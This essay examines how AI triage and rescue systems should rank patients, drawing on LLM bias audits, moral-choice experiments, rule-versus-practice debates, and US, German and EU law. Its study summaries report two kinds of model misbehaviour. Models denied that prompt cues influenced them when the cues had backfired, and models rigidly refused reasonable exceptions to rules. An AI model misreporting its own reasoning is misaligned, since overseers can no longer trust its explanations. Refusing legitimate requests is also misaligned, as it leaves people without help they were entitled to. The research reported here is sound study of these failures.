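Young and Matthews tested whether a patient's sex changes the ranking. They built 9,346 pairs of cases from the records of a Boston hospital and gave each patient an invented name. The patients in each pair had the same symptoms, vital signs, age and medicines, and differed only in sex and first name. They put the cases to five models with four kinds of prompt and collected 374,275 answers.

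The table compares the standard prompt with one that removed the name, age and sex. The last two columns show the number of women the model ranked as less urgent than their male counterparts, divided by the number of men it ranked as less urgent than their female counterparts.

| Model | Pairs ranked differently, details shown | Details removed | Women ranked lower per man, details shown | Details removed |
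|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 | 0.99 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Young and Matthews decided in advance to count a model as sensitive to gender if it ranked more than 5% of pairs differently, and all five models exceeded that threshold. But the two cases in a pair should be identical once the details are removed, so any difference that remains is probably noise from inconsistent answers. Judging by those remaining differences, noise could account for most of the differences for DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron. Young and Matthews measured noise directly only for Gemini, which changed its answer in two of 499 repeated cases.

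The direction of the differences is better evidence of bias, because noise should lower men's and women's rankings equally often. DeepSeek ranked the woman lower in about 8% of pairs and the man lower in about 4%. For chest pain, it ranked the woman lower in 91 pairs and the man lower in ten. Removing the details brought its overall ratio to 1.00.

When Young and Matthews removed the name and sex but kept the age, DeepSeek's ratio was 1.25, which they attribute to age. However, they compared the model's answer to the edited case with its answer to the original, which mentioned the patient's sex, so the remaining bias could still come from sex.

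Blinding a model to demographics reduced its agreement with staff, because age matters medically. Gemini's agreement barely fell, from 0.598 to 0.584, but Nemotron's fell from 0.436 to 0.208. Telling a model to ignore demographics was unreliable. The instruction reduced Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10, but GPT-4.1-Nano then ranked 38.1% of pairs differently, up from 9.9%.

These biases may not simply copy hospital practice. After a heart attack, women under 50 fare worst relative to men of the same age. But Gemini showed no bias against women under 45 and the strongest bias against those over 65. A model can evidently learn a pattern from its training text that differs from the one in medical records.

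Each model also passed a common fairness check, which tests whether men and women at the same predicted level were later admitted to hospital at similar rates. The largest gap for DeepSeek was 1.3 percentage points, despite its bias against women in paired cases, so a hospital that ran only this check would have missed the bias. Staff also decide who is admitted, so if doctors admit too few women, the check compares the models' predictions with biased outcomes.

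Removing names and demographic details from a patient's record leaves other details that correlate with them. Zhang added 32 background details to patients' cases, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version, and asked GPT-4o-mini to assign an Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level. About three-quarters of the details made a statistically significant difference to the level assigned. For example, the model treated arrival by ambulance as a sign of severe illness. In the Boston records, white patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients with the same ESI level, so the model could favour white patients even if race was never mentioned.

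Zhang's figure of three-quarters is probably too high as a measure of bias, because some of the details are medically relevant. A nurse could reasonably worry more about someone who left hospital within the past two weeks. Arrival by ambulance also often indicates a serious problem, so removing it from a triage record is hard to defend.

The largest audit so far is by Omar and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to Young and Matthews, the audit tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real, in 32 demographic versions each, and found biases across the models in 1.7 million answers. The ChatGPT Health test, by contrast, found no significant effect of race or gender, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation*, but it was much smaller and could easily have missed a small bias. *From Promising Capability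 to Pervasive Bias* (2025) reports that averages can also hide bias, because differences between men and women may be concentrated in certain racial groups.

### Asking a model whom to save

In triage tests, models judge which patient is most urgent, and the choice between lives is left implicit. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce asked 12 language models to make that choice directly, between two patients who needed the same kidney. One had no history of unhealthy behaviour. The other had drunk heavily, smoked or taken drugs, but had since stopped. The researchers tested seven of the models both with and without extended reasoning, and compared all the answers with those of people in an earlier study.

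In a related set of cases, people and models held the second patient about equally responsible for the behaviour, with ratings of 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5. But 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient with the healthier past, while models usually chose at random. Models with extended reasoning picked that patient 9.4% of the time, and other models 24.7%.

The models were fairly consistent, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. They rated the unfairness of deciding by past behaviour at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people, and they declined to decide that way. In their written reasoning, they usually acknowledged the patient's responsibility but set it aside in favour of equal treatment. New York's ventilator guideline doesn't rank patients by blame either, and it uses a lottery between adults with the same priority. The models' answers are therefore closer to that stated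 norm than to the preferences of the people surveyed.

Some models behaved differently. Llama 4 Scout almost always chose the patient with the healthier past, while GPT-5.4-mini gave the kidney to the one with the less healthy past in about 20% of cases, which only 3.2% of people did. The patients were otherwise alike, which made a lottery an easy answer, so the result doesn't show what the models would do if one patient had a much better chance of survival.

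A preference for equality may do more harm when patients have different needs. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested 11 models on conflicts between four principles of medical ethics. Justice had the highest win rate in all of them, at 57% to 70%, and the models mostly interpreted it as equal shares. If a hospital split its budget equally among patients, someone with a rare and severe disease might not get enough to pay for any useful treatment.

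Small changes in wording can also alter a model's choices. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) had five models choose which of two groups to save from death. Each group had one to ten members, and the groups differed in sex, age, wealth, nationality or handedness. The researchers then added a cue favouring one group, such as the user's personal preference, an emotional appeal or a claim about a survey.

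The cues shifted choices by 15 percentage points on average, while repeating the question unchanged shifted them by 1.1 points. In 17.7% of the cases where a cue had a statistically significant effect, it backfired. For instance, DeepSeek normally chose to save six old people over five young people, but when the user urged it to save the old, it saved the young in six of eight runs.

Blandfort and colleagues then asked the models whether anything in the prompt had influenced them. In 78% of the trials in which a cue had backfired, the model correctly identified the cue but denied that it had made a difference. Some denials may have been correct, because the model might have made the same choice in that run without the cue. Even so, a model's explanation is a poor guide to whether outside pressure affected it.

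During the pandemic, relatives who objected forcefully to a hospital transfer sometimes affected which patients were moved. If a nurse typed a family's plea into the notes, it could also change a language model's ranking, either as the family wanted or in the opposite direction. However, the experiment tested choices between groups without medical details, and including those details might reduce the effect of such cues.

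### Tuning a system to chosen people

DARPA's In the Moment programme instead tunes a system to the attributes of human decision-makers whom an organisation has chosen. It starts from the fact that experts disagree about hard cases, which may have no single right answer.

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, built a set of 62 triage scenarios for this purpose. Each has several possible answers, which the researchers labelled by the attribute that would lead someone to choose them:

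- **Protocol focus:** how closely the person sticks to the rules.
- **Fairness:** how much weight they give to treating people equally.
- **Risk aversion:** how far they avoid uncertain options.
- **Continuing care:** whether they stay with a patient they have begun to treat.
- **Moral desert:** whether they favour people who seem to deserve help more.
- **Utilitarianism:** how much they care about the total benefit.

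To steer a language model's decisions, the researchers described the desired attribute in the prompt and checked whether the model picked the matching answer. They found that this could align models' decisions with different attributes without further training.

*ALIGN* (2025) uses the same scenarios in software that lets people compare differently tuned versions of an AI system side by side. In one scenario, the decision-maker has to choose between treating a thief, who has the more serious injuries, and treating someone else. The untuned system treated the thief first because of those injuries. A version tuned to moral desert would presumably be more likely to make the thief wait.

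These results show that a prompt can change which answer a model selects, but they don't show that casualties would fare better. Each attribute has only about ten scenarios, and a medic's answers on paper are a stated norm, which may differ from what the same medic does under fire. Blandfort and colleagues' results also suggest a weakness in tuning by prompt. If one sentence can give a system a medic's priorities, another sentence later in the conversation may change them.

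A system that perfectly matches the medic it is modelled on will also copy that medic's faults. It could spread them further than the medic could, because it would make the same choice at every site where the military uses it. It has an advantage over a model trained on old records because someone has to name the attributes and choose the medic, so others can object to both.

### Stanford's vaccine formula

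Rules that people write without machine learning can also go wrong. Stanford Medical Center began vaccinating its staff against Covid-19 on 18 December 2020, using a formula to decide who would get the first doses. The hospital offered one to only seven of its roughly 1,300 residents and fellows, the doctors in training who were treating patients on the front line. About 100 of them protested at the event where the hospital had planned to celebrate the first injections, according to BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020).

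A chief resident's email to colleagues, reported by Michigan Public (2020), said the formula was supposed to favour the health workers at highest risk of infection. The formula considered factors such as a person's age and the unit where they worked. Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020) reported that residents move between units and had no assigned location, so they scored zero on that factor. They also got fewer points because they were young.

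Researchers make a similar mistake when they enter a missing part of a SOFA score as normal, because they treat a gap in the records as a finding about the patient. At Stanford, the gap affected a whole group, which was among those most exposed to the virus.

Older hospital staff were more likely to die if they caught Covid-19, while staff who spent all day with infected patients were more likely to catch it. PBS's *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm* points out that a hospital has to decide whether it mainly wants to prevent deaths or infections, since the two aims can lead to different weights for age and exposure. Giving points for both sets a trade-off between these aims, even if nobody has discussed it.

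Stanford's hospital managers blamed the algorithm, but people had chosen its factors and approved its use. Niraj Sehgal, the chief medical officer, apologised and said that giving residents low priority "was not the intent at all", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stanford ‘neglecting its front-line workers’ in COVID-19 vaccine rollout, doctors say* (2020). Government Technology's *Stanford Vaccine Algorithm Left Frontline Workers at Back of Line* reports that UCSF Medical Center in San Francisco avoided the problem by asking experts to identify the employees who had the most contact with patients, and janitors were among those identified.

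Stanford could have caught the error by counting the residents on the list, without understanding the formula. Residents noticed the error and contacted the vaccine task force, which allegedly did not change the list.

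## What a gap between rule and practice shows about the rule

Stanford's managers used a formula that served a different aim from the one they stated. Designers of triage and rescue software face a similar mismatch, because people in emergencies often state one rule and follow another. By custom, women and children are saved first in a shipwreck, yet women's survival rate in the wrecks that Elinder and Erixson studied was about 17 percentage points lower than men's. The records alone don't show whether the custom was never the real norm or whether people failed to live up to it. A designer who concludes the first might build a machine that copies what people did, while one who concludes the second might build a machine that follows the custom.

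### Why the records can't settle it

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, consider the argument that dishonesty is ethical because few people are honest. The argument is invalid, because a description of what people do can't by itself establish what they ought to do. Philosophers call this mistake the naturalistic fallacy. A designer could try to fix the argument by adding the premise that machines ought to reflect whatever values people display, but that premise implies that a machine built in a slave-owning society ought to support slavery.

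They also discuss a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. On a crowded New York street, it might have learned to jostle people instead. The wheelchair behaved well because it learned from well-behaved pedestrians, so the ethical judgement lay in the choice of data. Training an evacuation system on data from the *Titanic* and leaving out the *Arctic* would be the same sort of choice.

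Copying the written rule has the same problem as copying actual practice, since both only show what people did. Madrid's regional government circulated criteria for keeping care-home residents out of hospital, but that doesn't make the criteria right.

More data on behaviour wouldn't help either, according to a theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat a person's behaviour, π, as the product of what the person wants, R, and a planner, p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes:

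p(R) = π

An observer sees only behaviour. Any behaviour is compatible with any set of wants, because the planner that turns wants into behaviour could ignore the wants and produce the same behaviour.

Suppose a sailor takes a seat in the first lifeboat and leaves the passengers behind. He may want to live and have planned well, he may want to save the passengers and have panicked, or he may want to drown and always do the opposite of what would achieve his goals. The last explanation is absurd, but it fits his behaviour perfectly. It is also about as simple to describe as the first, because it only reverses the signs of p (how he plans) and R (what he wants), so a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule it out.

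People dismiss the absurd reading because they share assumptions about what humans usually want and how they usually go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers have to build in such assumptions because observation alone cannot supply them. Even modest assumptions, such as that most people want to live and that witnesses sometimes tell the truth, make it possible to explain why a particular rule and a particular practice differed.

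### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

| Why people departed from the rule | Evidence that would support this | What to do about the rule |
|---|---|---|
| They couldn't carry it out | People comply once someone removes the obstacle, and nobody gains by the failure | Simplify it, or fix the equipment and training |
| It was wrong and they saw this | People with nothing to gain also break it, do so openly and can say why | Rewrite it or add an exception |
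| They followed their own interest | Departures favour whoever is deciding, and supervision reduces them | Enforce it, if it is otherwise sound |
| Nothing had triggered it | Nobody gave the order or declared the emergency | Judge it on other evidence, and check the trigger |

On the *Lusitania*, it is plausible that people were unable to follow the rule. The captain ordered women and children first, but the boats were hard to launch. Women survived almost as often as men, and passengers almost as often as crew. These similar rates fit a crew that couldn't launch the boats better than one that kept them for itself. But the rates could also be similar because some men gave way while others pushed ahead.

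Removing the obstacle and seeing what happens is more informative. For example, Britain's Ten Second Triage tool dropped the counting of breaths, and responders in an exercise sorted casualties in about a quarter of the time without losing accuracy.

Philosophers often say that "ought implies can", a principle usually credited to Immanuel Kant. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so sailors who can't lower a boat do no wrong by failing to put women in it. But people often fail to do things they could have done, so a failure to follow a rule doesn't show that following it was impossible. The soldiers on the *Birkenhead* held back while their ship sank in 20 minutes, so holding back is at least possible for people under military discipline. Inability during an emergency also doesn't excuse earlier failures. Third-class passengers on the *Titanic* couldn't go straight to boats they had never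 been shown, but a drill could have shown them where the boats were.

A bad rule partly explains what happened in the south tower of the World Trade Center, where an announcement told people to return to their offices. A supervisor who said to ignore it did so openly and urged others to leave too, which people looking after only themselves don't usually do. The advice turned out to be right, but the supervisor couldn't have known that a second plane was coming, so one good outcome is weak evidence of good judgement. A pattern across many cases would be stronger evidence.

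The first lifeboat to leave the *Principessa Mafalda* reportedly carried almost nobody but crew, and self-interest is the obvious explanation. One way to test that explanation is to see whether people follow the rule when someone enforces it. Uppsala University's *Titanic is an Exception among Disasters at Sea* (2012), which summarises Elinder and Erixson's results, states that women survived more often than men only where someone enforced the captain's order with threats of violence. If threats can make men wait, the men were able to wait all along. The test does not always give this result, since men on the *Northfleet* rushed the boats despite threats and a gunshot.

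People can also easily see self-interest where there was none. In the main sample, at most three of the 16 captains may have left early. The rest died with their ships or seem to have stayed as long as they could. Yet Uppsala University describes captains who save themselves before their passengers as common.

In spring 2020, doctors in New York gave ventilators to patients in the state guideline's lowest category because the state had not put the guideline into effect. The doctors weren't breaking it, so their behaviour doesn't show what they thought of it. Similarly, Elinder and Erixson recorded an order to put women first on only five of 18 ships. Low survival among women on the other ships doesn't show how the men would have responded to an order. However, the trigger that puts a rule into effect can itself be a fault if staff are already rationing care before anyone is able to declare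 an emergency.

Several explanations can apply to one decision. After the lifts failed at Memorial Medical Center, the doctors stopped evacuating the sickest patients first, largely because they no longer could. But inability doesn't explain why patients with "do not resuscitate" orders were last in line both before and after the power failed, since such an order doesn't make a patient harder to move. The doctors put them last because they misjudged what these patients had to lose.

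Habit may also keep a practice going when none of the four explanations applies. *A norm about harvest division* (2025) examines how Derung farmers in south-west China share crops they have grown together. They usually divide the harvest by household, although most of them would rather divide it according to who did the work. Most also predicted correctly that others shared this preference, and they don't fear punishment, since people generally approve of other divisions. The study concludes that they want to follow tradition. Software trained on how they divide harvests would learn the household rule, but brief interviews would reveal that most of them prefer another.

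### The case for learning from practice

Experienced responders may know things that no protocol contains. Srirag and colleagues had three expert clinicians and six language models read 50 simulated triage conversations in stages and choose when to commit to an urgency level. The clinicians tended to wait for the later exchanges. Their agreement with the correct levels was between 0.89 and 0.94 on weighted kappa, while the best model reached 0.295. The correct levels came from a standard written index, so the clinicians' scores reflect skill at applying a protocol rather than improving on it. But part of that skill is knowing when they have heard enough to decide, which is hard to write down.

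Designers also can't list every norm in advance. *Norm mining, identification, and detection* (2026) argues that norms vary by place and change over time, so machines need to learn them from observed behaviour. Following familiar norms also makes a machine predictable, and *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024) notes that predictability fosters trust. In a crowded stairwell, a robot that moves as people expect may be safer than one that follows a cleverer rule they don't recognise.

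People are also good at noticing when a rule doesn't fit. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave 303 people and a range of language models a policy and a case that broke it, by a little or a lot. Among the people, 83.3% would drive through a red light to help someone who had fainted on the pavement ahead. While 59.6% would approve a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted area, only 9.4% would approve one 15 miles outside it. The models refused almost every exception, however small.

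Telling the models to reason as a consequentialist or a virtue ethicist made little difference. Training them on people's decisions and the reasons behind those decisions worked much better. With just 50 such examples, OpenAI's models also made more human-like decisions in unrelated scenarios. Training on the decisions alone was less effective, which is a good reason to record why a nurse overrode a triage level as well as the override itself.

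These results don't transfer easily to triage. The participants said what they would do, so the figures are closer to a stated norm than to actual practice. Also, a shop that accepts a torn shirt harms no other customer, but a doctor who bends the rules for one patient may take a bed from another, who might not have arrived yet.

Another argument for practice is that a rule saves lives only if people follow it. Suppose rule A would save 30 lives if everyone followed it and rule B would save 20, but only a fifth of staff would follow A while four-fifths would follow B. If lives saved rise in proportion to compliance, A saves six people and B saves 16. A machine that followed either rule every time would save more people with A, so designers shouldn't assume that the best rule for people is also the best one for software.

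### The case against

Practice also reflects who had power, who was near the exit and who was afraid. First-class passengers on the *Titanic* slept close to the boats, and some families during the pandemic prevented a relative's transfer by threatening staff. A model trained on the outcomes could learn that rich, well-placed and forceful people go first, because the outcomes don't show that nobody had defended this as a rule.

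Coggins and Steinert warned that people may publicly follow a norm they privately dislike. They also describe three other problems with machines that copy norms. One is the "path of least resistance". Employees may sincerely believe in treating women leaders fairly and still ignore their instructions, because old habits are hard to break. A machine trained on these employees' behaviour would learn the habit but not the belief.

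Norms also go out of date, sometimes within weeks, as when Europeans stopped shaking hands in 2020. A machine that updates slowly would have kept following the old norm, but one that updates quickly may mistake violations for a new norm, because the first people to abandon a norm look the same as people breaking it. In a hospital, a machine that updates quickly might treat the way beds were allocated during a month of severe shortage as the new standard for who deserves one.

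Machines can also change the norms around them. If people see a robot uphold an unpopular norm, they may conclude that everyone else supports it and keep their objections to themselves. A new doctor who sees software rank frail patients last every day might likewise assume that colleagues have agreed to this ranking.

Research on "normative competence", the ability to recognise and follow a community's norms, offers a partial answer. *Reading the Room* (2026) places a language model among simulated agents that exclude anyone who breaks a community norm, such as using a smiley face. Some agents also have unenforced personal habits, such as writing in lower case. The model should learn the norm and ignore the habits, as children do when they copy adults selectively. Even a frontier model's success at following norms varied considerably. *NormGym* (2026) tests a similar ability with deliberately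 arbitrary norms, so that a model can't rely on what it already knows.

A machine that looked for social pressure would be less likely to mistake one nurse's habit for hospital policy. But enforcement doesn't make a norm good, or even popular. The students who drank to fit in believed their classmates would disapprove if they stopped, so the machine would still have learned to treat drinking as a norm.

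Coggins and Steinert want researchers to keep working on norm-following robots. They recommend asking people whether they endorse a norm or follow it only because others expect them to, and including marginalised groups in the design. The working group that drafted Britain's rule for allocating the last intensive care bed did some of this when it consulted age and disability groups and revised its draft.

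Asking people what they endorse gives more weight to what they judge on reflection than to how they behave under stress. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people are the data of ethics, much as observations are the data of science. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker object that experts disagree, that irrelevant details can sway moral intuitions, and that ethicists' intuitions don't differ much from anyone else's. These are good reasons not to treat a panel's verdict as proof, but weaker reasons to prefer behaviour, because a man who shoved past others on a burning ship and is ashamed of it a year later is probably judging better then than he did on the ship.

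Kim, Donaldson and Hooker propose that ethical principles should determine which facts matter, and observation should establish whether those facts hold. If the principle is to save the most lives, hospital records can help estimate each patient's chances, but they can't show that saving the most lives is the right aim. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) argues for anchoring AI systems in ethical concepts rather than having them merely imitate people.

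A model of past practice can still help people examine that practice. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* calls such models "bias mirrors". Women with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, are more likely than men to get a low urgency score. A hospital could train a model on its own decisions to look for patterns like this, without ever using it to rank patients.

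### Which human limits apply to a machine

A machine has no life to save, so it has no reason to take the first lifeboat out of fear. But the people who build and buy it do have interests, and a hospital might choose software that reduces its legal risk over software that saves more patients. Self-interest can therefore influence the design months before the emergency, where witnesses to the emergency won't see it.

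Machines don't tire either, which makes longer rules practical. *ALLMTS* (2026) automates the guidelines that nurses use on telephone helplines. Each guideline lists questions from the most urgent to the least, and the first positive answer determines the level of care. A language model interprets what the caller says, and fixed code turns the answers into a recommendation. The system recommended the right level of care 95% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model alone, and its overtriage rate was 2% rather than 44%. A hospital could use a checklist like this overnight, when a tired nurse might skip questions.

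But following a rule reliably is dangerous if the rule is bad. When Walsh and colleagues used a computer to apply New York's guideline to Covid-19 patients, most of those who had actually survived would have been refused a ventilator or taken off one. Real doctors might have balked at some of those withdrawals, which would have looked like non-compliance but saved some of those patients.

A rule applied by software may still depend on people to carry it out. Software can select the patient who should lose a ventilator without being hindered by distress, but a nurse still has to switch the ventilator off. If nurses refuse, the rule is no easier to carry out than it was before.

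Language models may also stick to rules that people would rightly break. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) list four reasons a rule may not deserve to be followed: whoever imposed it may have lacked the authority, its content may be unjust or pointless, someone may be applying it unfairly, or the case may justify an exception. When they asked models for help getting round such rules, the models refused 75.4% of the time. The models engaged with what was wrong with the rule in 57.5% of cases, but this often did not change their answer.

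A chatbot has some reason for caution, since it can't check a stranger's story. The study also included only cases in which a reasonable person would see the injustice at once, and disputes over triage are rarely that clear. Even so, a hospital shouldn't count on a language model to object to a bad protocol as a good nurse might.

Designers can adjust this tendency to some extent. Hu and colleagues found that protocol focus, or how closely a decision-maker sticks to the rules, was among the easier attributes to steer by prompt, but they tested it on only three scenarios. Adjusting how often a model makes exceptions also doesn't help it recognise which exceptions are good.

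It needs context for that, and machines often lack context or misuse it. Srirag and colleagues found that deleting the opening exchanges of a triage conversation changed the models' agreement with the correct levels, while deleting later exchanges barely affected it. The models had relied mainly on the first complaint, as a rushed nurse might, even though they were under no time pressure. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025), by a team in DARPA's casualty-sorting competition, proposes using such systems to support expert responders rather than replace them. A responder can supply the missing context, but only if they have enough time to look at the casualty as well as the screen.

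Machines also create reasons for departing from a rule, such as false alarms, that a person at the bedside would seldom have. A rule to send the nearest ambulance to anyone whose heart has stopped can be sound even when the alarms that trigger it are often false. If Copenhagen's software had dispatched ambulances itself, about seven in eight of those trips would have gone to people without a confirmed cardiac arrest, though some of them may have been seriously ill.

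Missing data can also make a triage rule hard to apply. If a patient's recorded SOFA score is 5 but nobody has tested the liver or blood clotting, the true score could be anywhere from 5 to 13, because each missing component can add as many as four points. Under New York's guideline, that range covers red, yellow and blue, from the highest priority for a ventilator to the lowest. Software that enters the missing tests as normal will code the patient red without indicating any doubt. A doctor might notice that the patient is jaundiced and order the liver test. Software could calculate the lowest and highest possible scores and flag any patient whose colour depends on the missing results, but someone has to decide beforehand who gets the ventilator until those results arrive.

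## Which emergency norms a triage or rescue system should adopt

The designers of a triage or rescue system have less freedom than the ethical debate suggests, because discrimination law already rules out some criteria for ranking people. American and European law limits the reasons a hospital may act on and increasingly requires someone to check the software, but it mostly doesn't specify which of two patients to save.

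### American disability law

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 forbids disability discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, which include almost every American hospital. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) enforces it through its Office for Civil Rights (OCR), which began examining state ventilator protocols in spring 2020.

HHS's *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020) describes a 2010 document that allegedly allowed Alabama's hospitals to refuse ventilators to people with "profound mental retardation" or "moderate to severe dementia". The document also seemed to allow age cut-offs. Alabama had issued new guidelines in February 2020, but some state websites still carried the old document, so it was unclear whether staff might follow it. Within days of hearing from the Office for Civil Rights, the state agreed to remove its links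 to the old document. It also promised not to single out particular disabilities or use categorical age cut-offs.

Pennsylvania agreed to revise its guidelines eight days later, according to JD Supra's *HHS OCR Announces Resolution of First COVID-19 Civil-Rights Investigations*. OCR's director called Utah's revised plan "the best yet". HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020) lists the changes:

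- **Life expectancy:** hospitals may not consider how long a patient would live in the long term.
- **Exclusions:** they may not turn away whole categories of people for age, disability or functional impairment.
- **Length of treatment:** they may not rank someone lower for needing more care or needing it for longer.
- **Scores:** they should adjust the survival score if a disability distorts it.
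- **Personal ventilators:** they should not give a patient's own ventilator to someone else.
- **Consent:** they may not press patients to forgo treatment, or impose blanket "do not resuscitate" policies to save resources.

The score adjustment can decide who gets a ventilator. A man who has never been able to speak would score 11 out of 15 on the Glasgow Coma Scale even when fully alert, which adds two points to his SOFA score. Software that reads the number from his record would rank him as if he had a brain injury.

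Alabama and Utah both settled without a finding of liability, so these cases don't establish that federal law required every change. Unlike Utah's plan, New York's 2015 guideline still puts long-term ventilator users through triage when they enter an acute hospital.

In 2024, HHS wrote more general rules under Section 504. HHS explains in a fact sheet that the ban on discrimination in medical treatment still applies under crisis standards of care. A doctor probably breaks the law by refusing a ventilator to someone with Alzheimer's disease and pneumonia simply because the patient's quality of life will be poor. A doctor may still withhold treatment that is very unlikely to work for the individual patient.

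The rules also forbid hospitals to use any tool that gives less value to extending a person's life because they are disabled. A hospital therefore can't count a year of life in a wheelchair as 0.7 of a year, which would turn 20 expected years into 14. *Value assessment methods* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) extends the ban to tools used under a contract or licence, so a hospital can't avoid it by buying the software from someone else.

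A separate rule under the Affordable Care Act, *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), applies directly to software. It forbids discrimination through such tools by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to find tools that use these traits as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination. A model may therefore use age, but the hospital has to examine how. The duty to search is narrower than the ban because it covers only inputs that measure the traits directly. A hospital could overlook a model that does not use race but gives weight to arrival by ambulance, even if doing so leads to racial discrimination.

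Recent lawsuits have left in place the parts of both sets of rules that matter for triage. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) reports that a court struck out only the provisions of the Affordable Care Act rule that concern gender identity. On 23 September 2026, another judge struck out the community living provisions of the Section 504 rules. The rest of those rules remain, according to DREDF, a disability rights organisation. However, the court left the states free to bring their other claims again.

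### Germany's triage law and its rules for cars

Germany went further and, for a time, told doctors which criterion to use. During the pandemic, nine people complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that parliament had left triage to the recommendations of medical associations. Eight of them feared that doctors would treat their impairments as signs of frailty or additional illness and rank them lower. The court found for those eight in *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations* (2021), holding that the legislature must protect disabled people from discrimination when intensive care runs short, but could choose how.

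The law that followed in December 2022 let doctors consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival, according to the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2025). They couldn't consider age, disability or frailty, and they couldn't take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. Two doctors, each with at least two years' experience in intensive care, generally had to examine the patients independently and agree. The law applied only if an infectious disease had contributed to the shortage, so it wouldn't have covered a shortage caused by an earthquake alone.

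Doctors challenged the law, and in September 2025 the same court declared it void. The judges found that it interfered with doctors' freedom to practise their profession, and that the federal parliament had no power to pass it because regulating triage is a matter for the states. They didn't decide whether the criteria or the ban on reallocation were right. Two of the eight judges dissented.

The duty from 2021 therefore still applies, although the law that parliament passed to fulfil it is no longer in force. Berlin's state government told the state parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, that it would help prepare a bill coordinated among the states. In April 2026 the Deutscher Behindertenrat, an alliance of disability organisations, was still calling for uniform rules across the states in its *Positionspapier des Deutschen Behindertenrats zur Umsetzung der Triage-Beschlüsse des Bundesverfassungsgerichts*.

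Germany has also set limits for driverless cars. In 2017 the transport ministry's ethics commission on automated driving published 20 rules. Under these rules, if a car can't avoid an accident, its software may not choose between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The software also may not offset one victim against another, though programming a car to reduce the number of people injured may be justifiable. The commission's rules were only advisory, but a 2021 law on autonomous driving prohibits software from weighing lives by personal characteristics.

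This rule fits hospitals only partly. A car that swerves into a pedestrian hits someone who would otherwise have been safe, whereas two patients who need the same ventilator will both die without it. A hospital that wants to save lives also has to consider patients' physical condition, because their chance of survival depends on it.

### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates how developers build and test triage and rescue software, but doesn't prescribe who should get help first. Its list of high-risk systems includes AI that classifies emergency calls, sets priorities for dispatching police, firefighters or ambulances, or triages emergency patients. Developers of these systems must manage the risks, examine their training data for bias, keep automatic logs, and design the software so that a person can oversee and override it.

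These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. The new date for the listed systems is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Until then, a European hospital can install triage software that doesn't meet these duties, although medical device and discrimination law still applies. The list doesn't mention robots that guide evacuees, and the Act exempts systems that only armies use, which would include some casualty-sorting drones.

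### What the public and clinicians accept

Staff will struggle to carry out a rule that most people reject, so public opinion matters even though it can't show that a norm is right. The 2020 British survey of 763 people by Wilkinson and colleagues asked who should get the only ventilator when two patients differed in one respect. Respondents could choose a patient or toss a coin. The size of the difference varied, so the results are ranges.

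| Patient preferred | Share choosing that patient | Utah's revised plan | Germany's 2022 law (now void) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chance of survival | 72–93% | Allowed, for short-term survival | Allowed, for short-term survival |
| Longer life expectancy | 78–83% | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Shorter treatment | 88–94% | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Younger | 71–79% | No exclusion by age | Not allowed |
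| Less frail | 60–69% | No exclusion by functional impairment | Not allowed |

Between 58% and 86% would also take a ventilator from a patient with a lower chance of survival and give it to a new patient with a higher chance. Many were willing to favour health workers and the parents of young children.

The public therefore supports several criteria that anti-discrimination law restricts. That support is not a reason to drop the law, which exists partly to protect minorities from majority preferences.

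People apply similar preferences to machines. In the Moral Machine, an online game reported by Awad and colleagues in 2018, players in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million choices about whom a driverless car should spare. They strongly favoured saving more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Germany's commission had ruled out favouring the young in 2017. The players were volunteers, so they don't represent any country's public.

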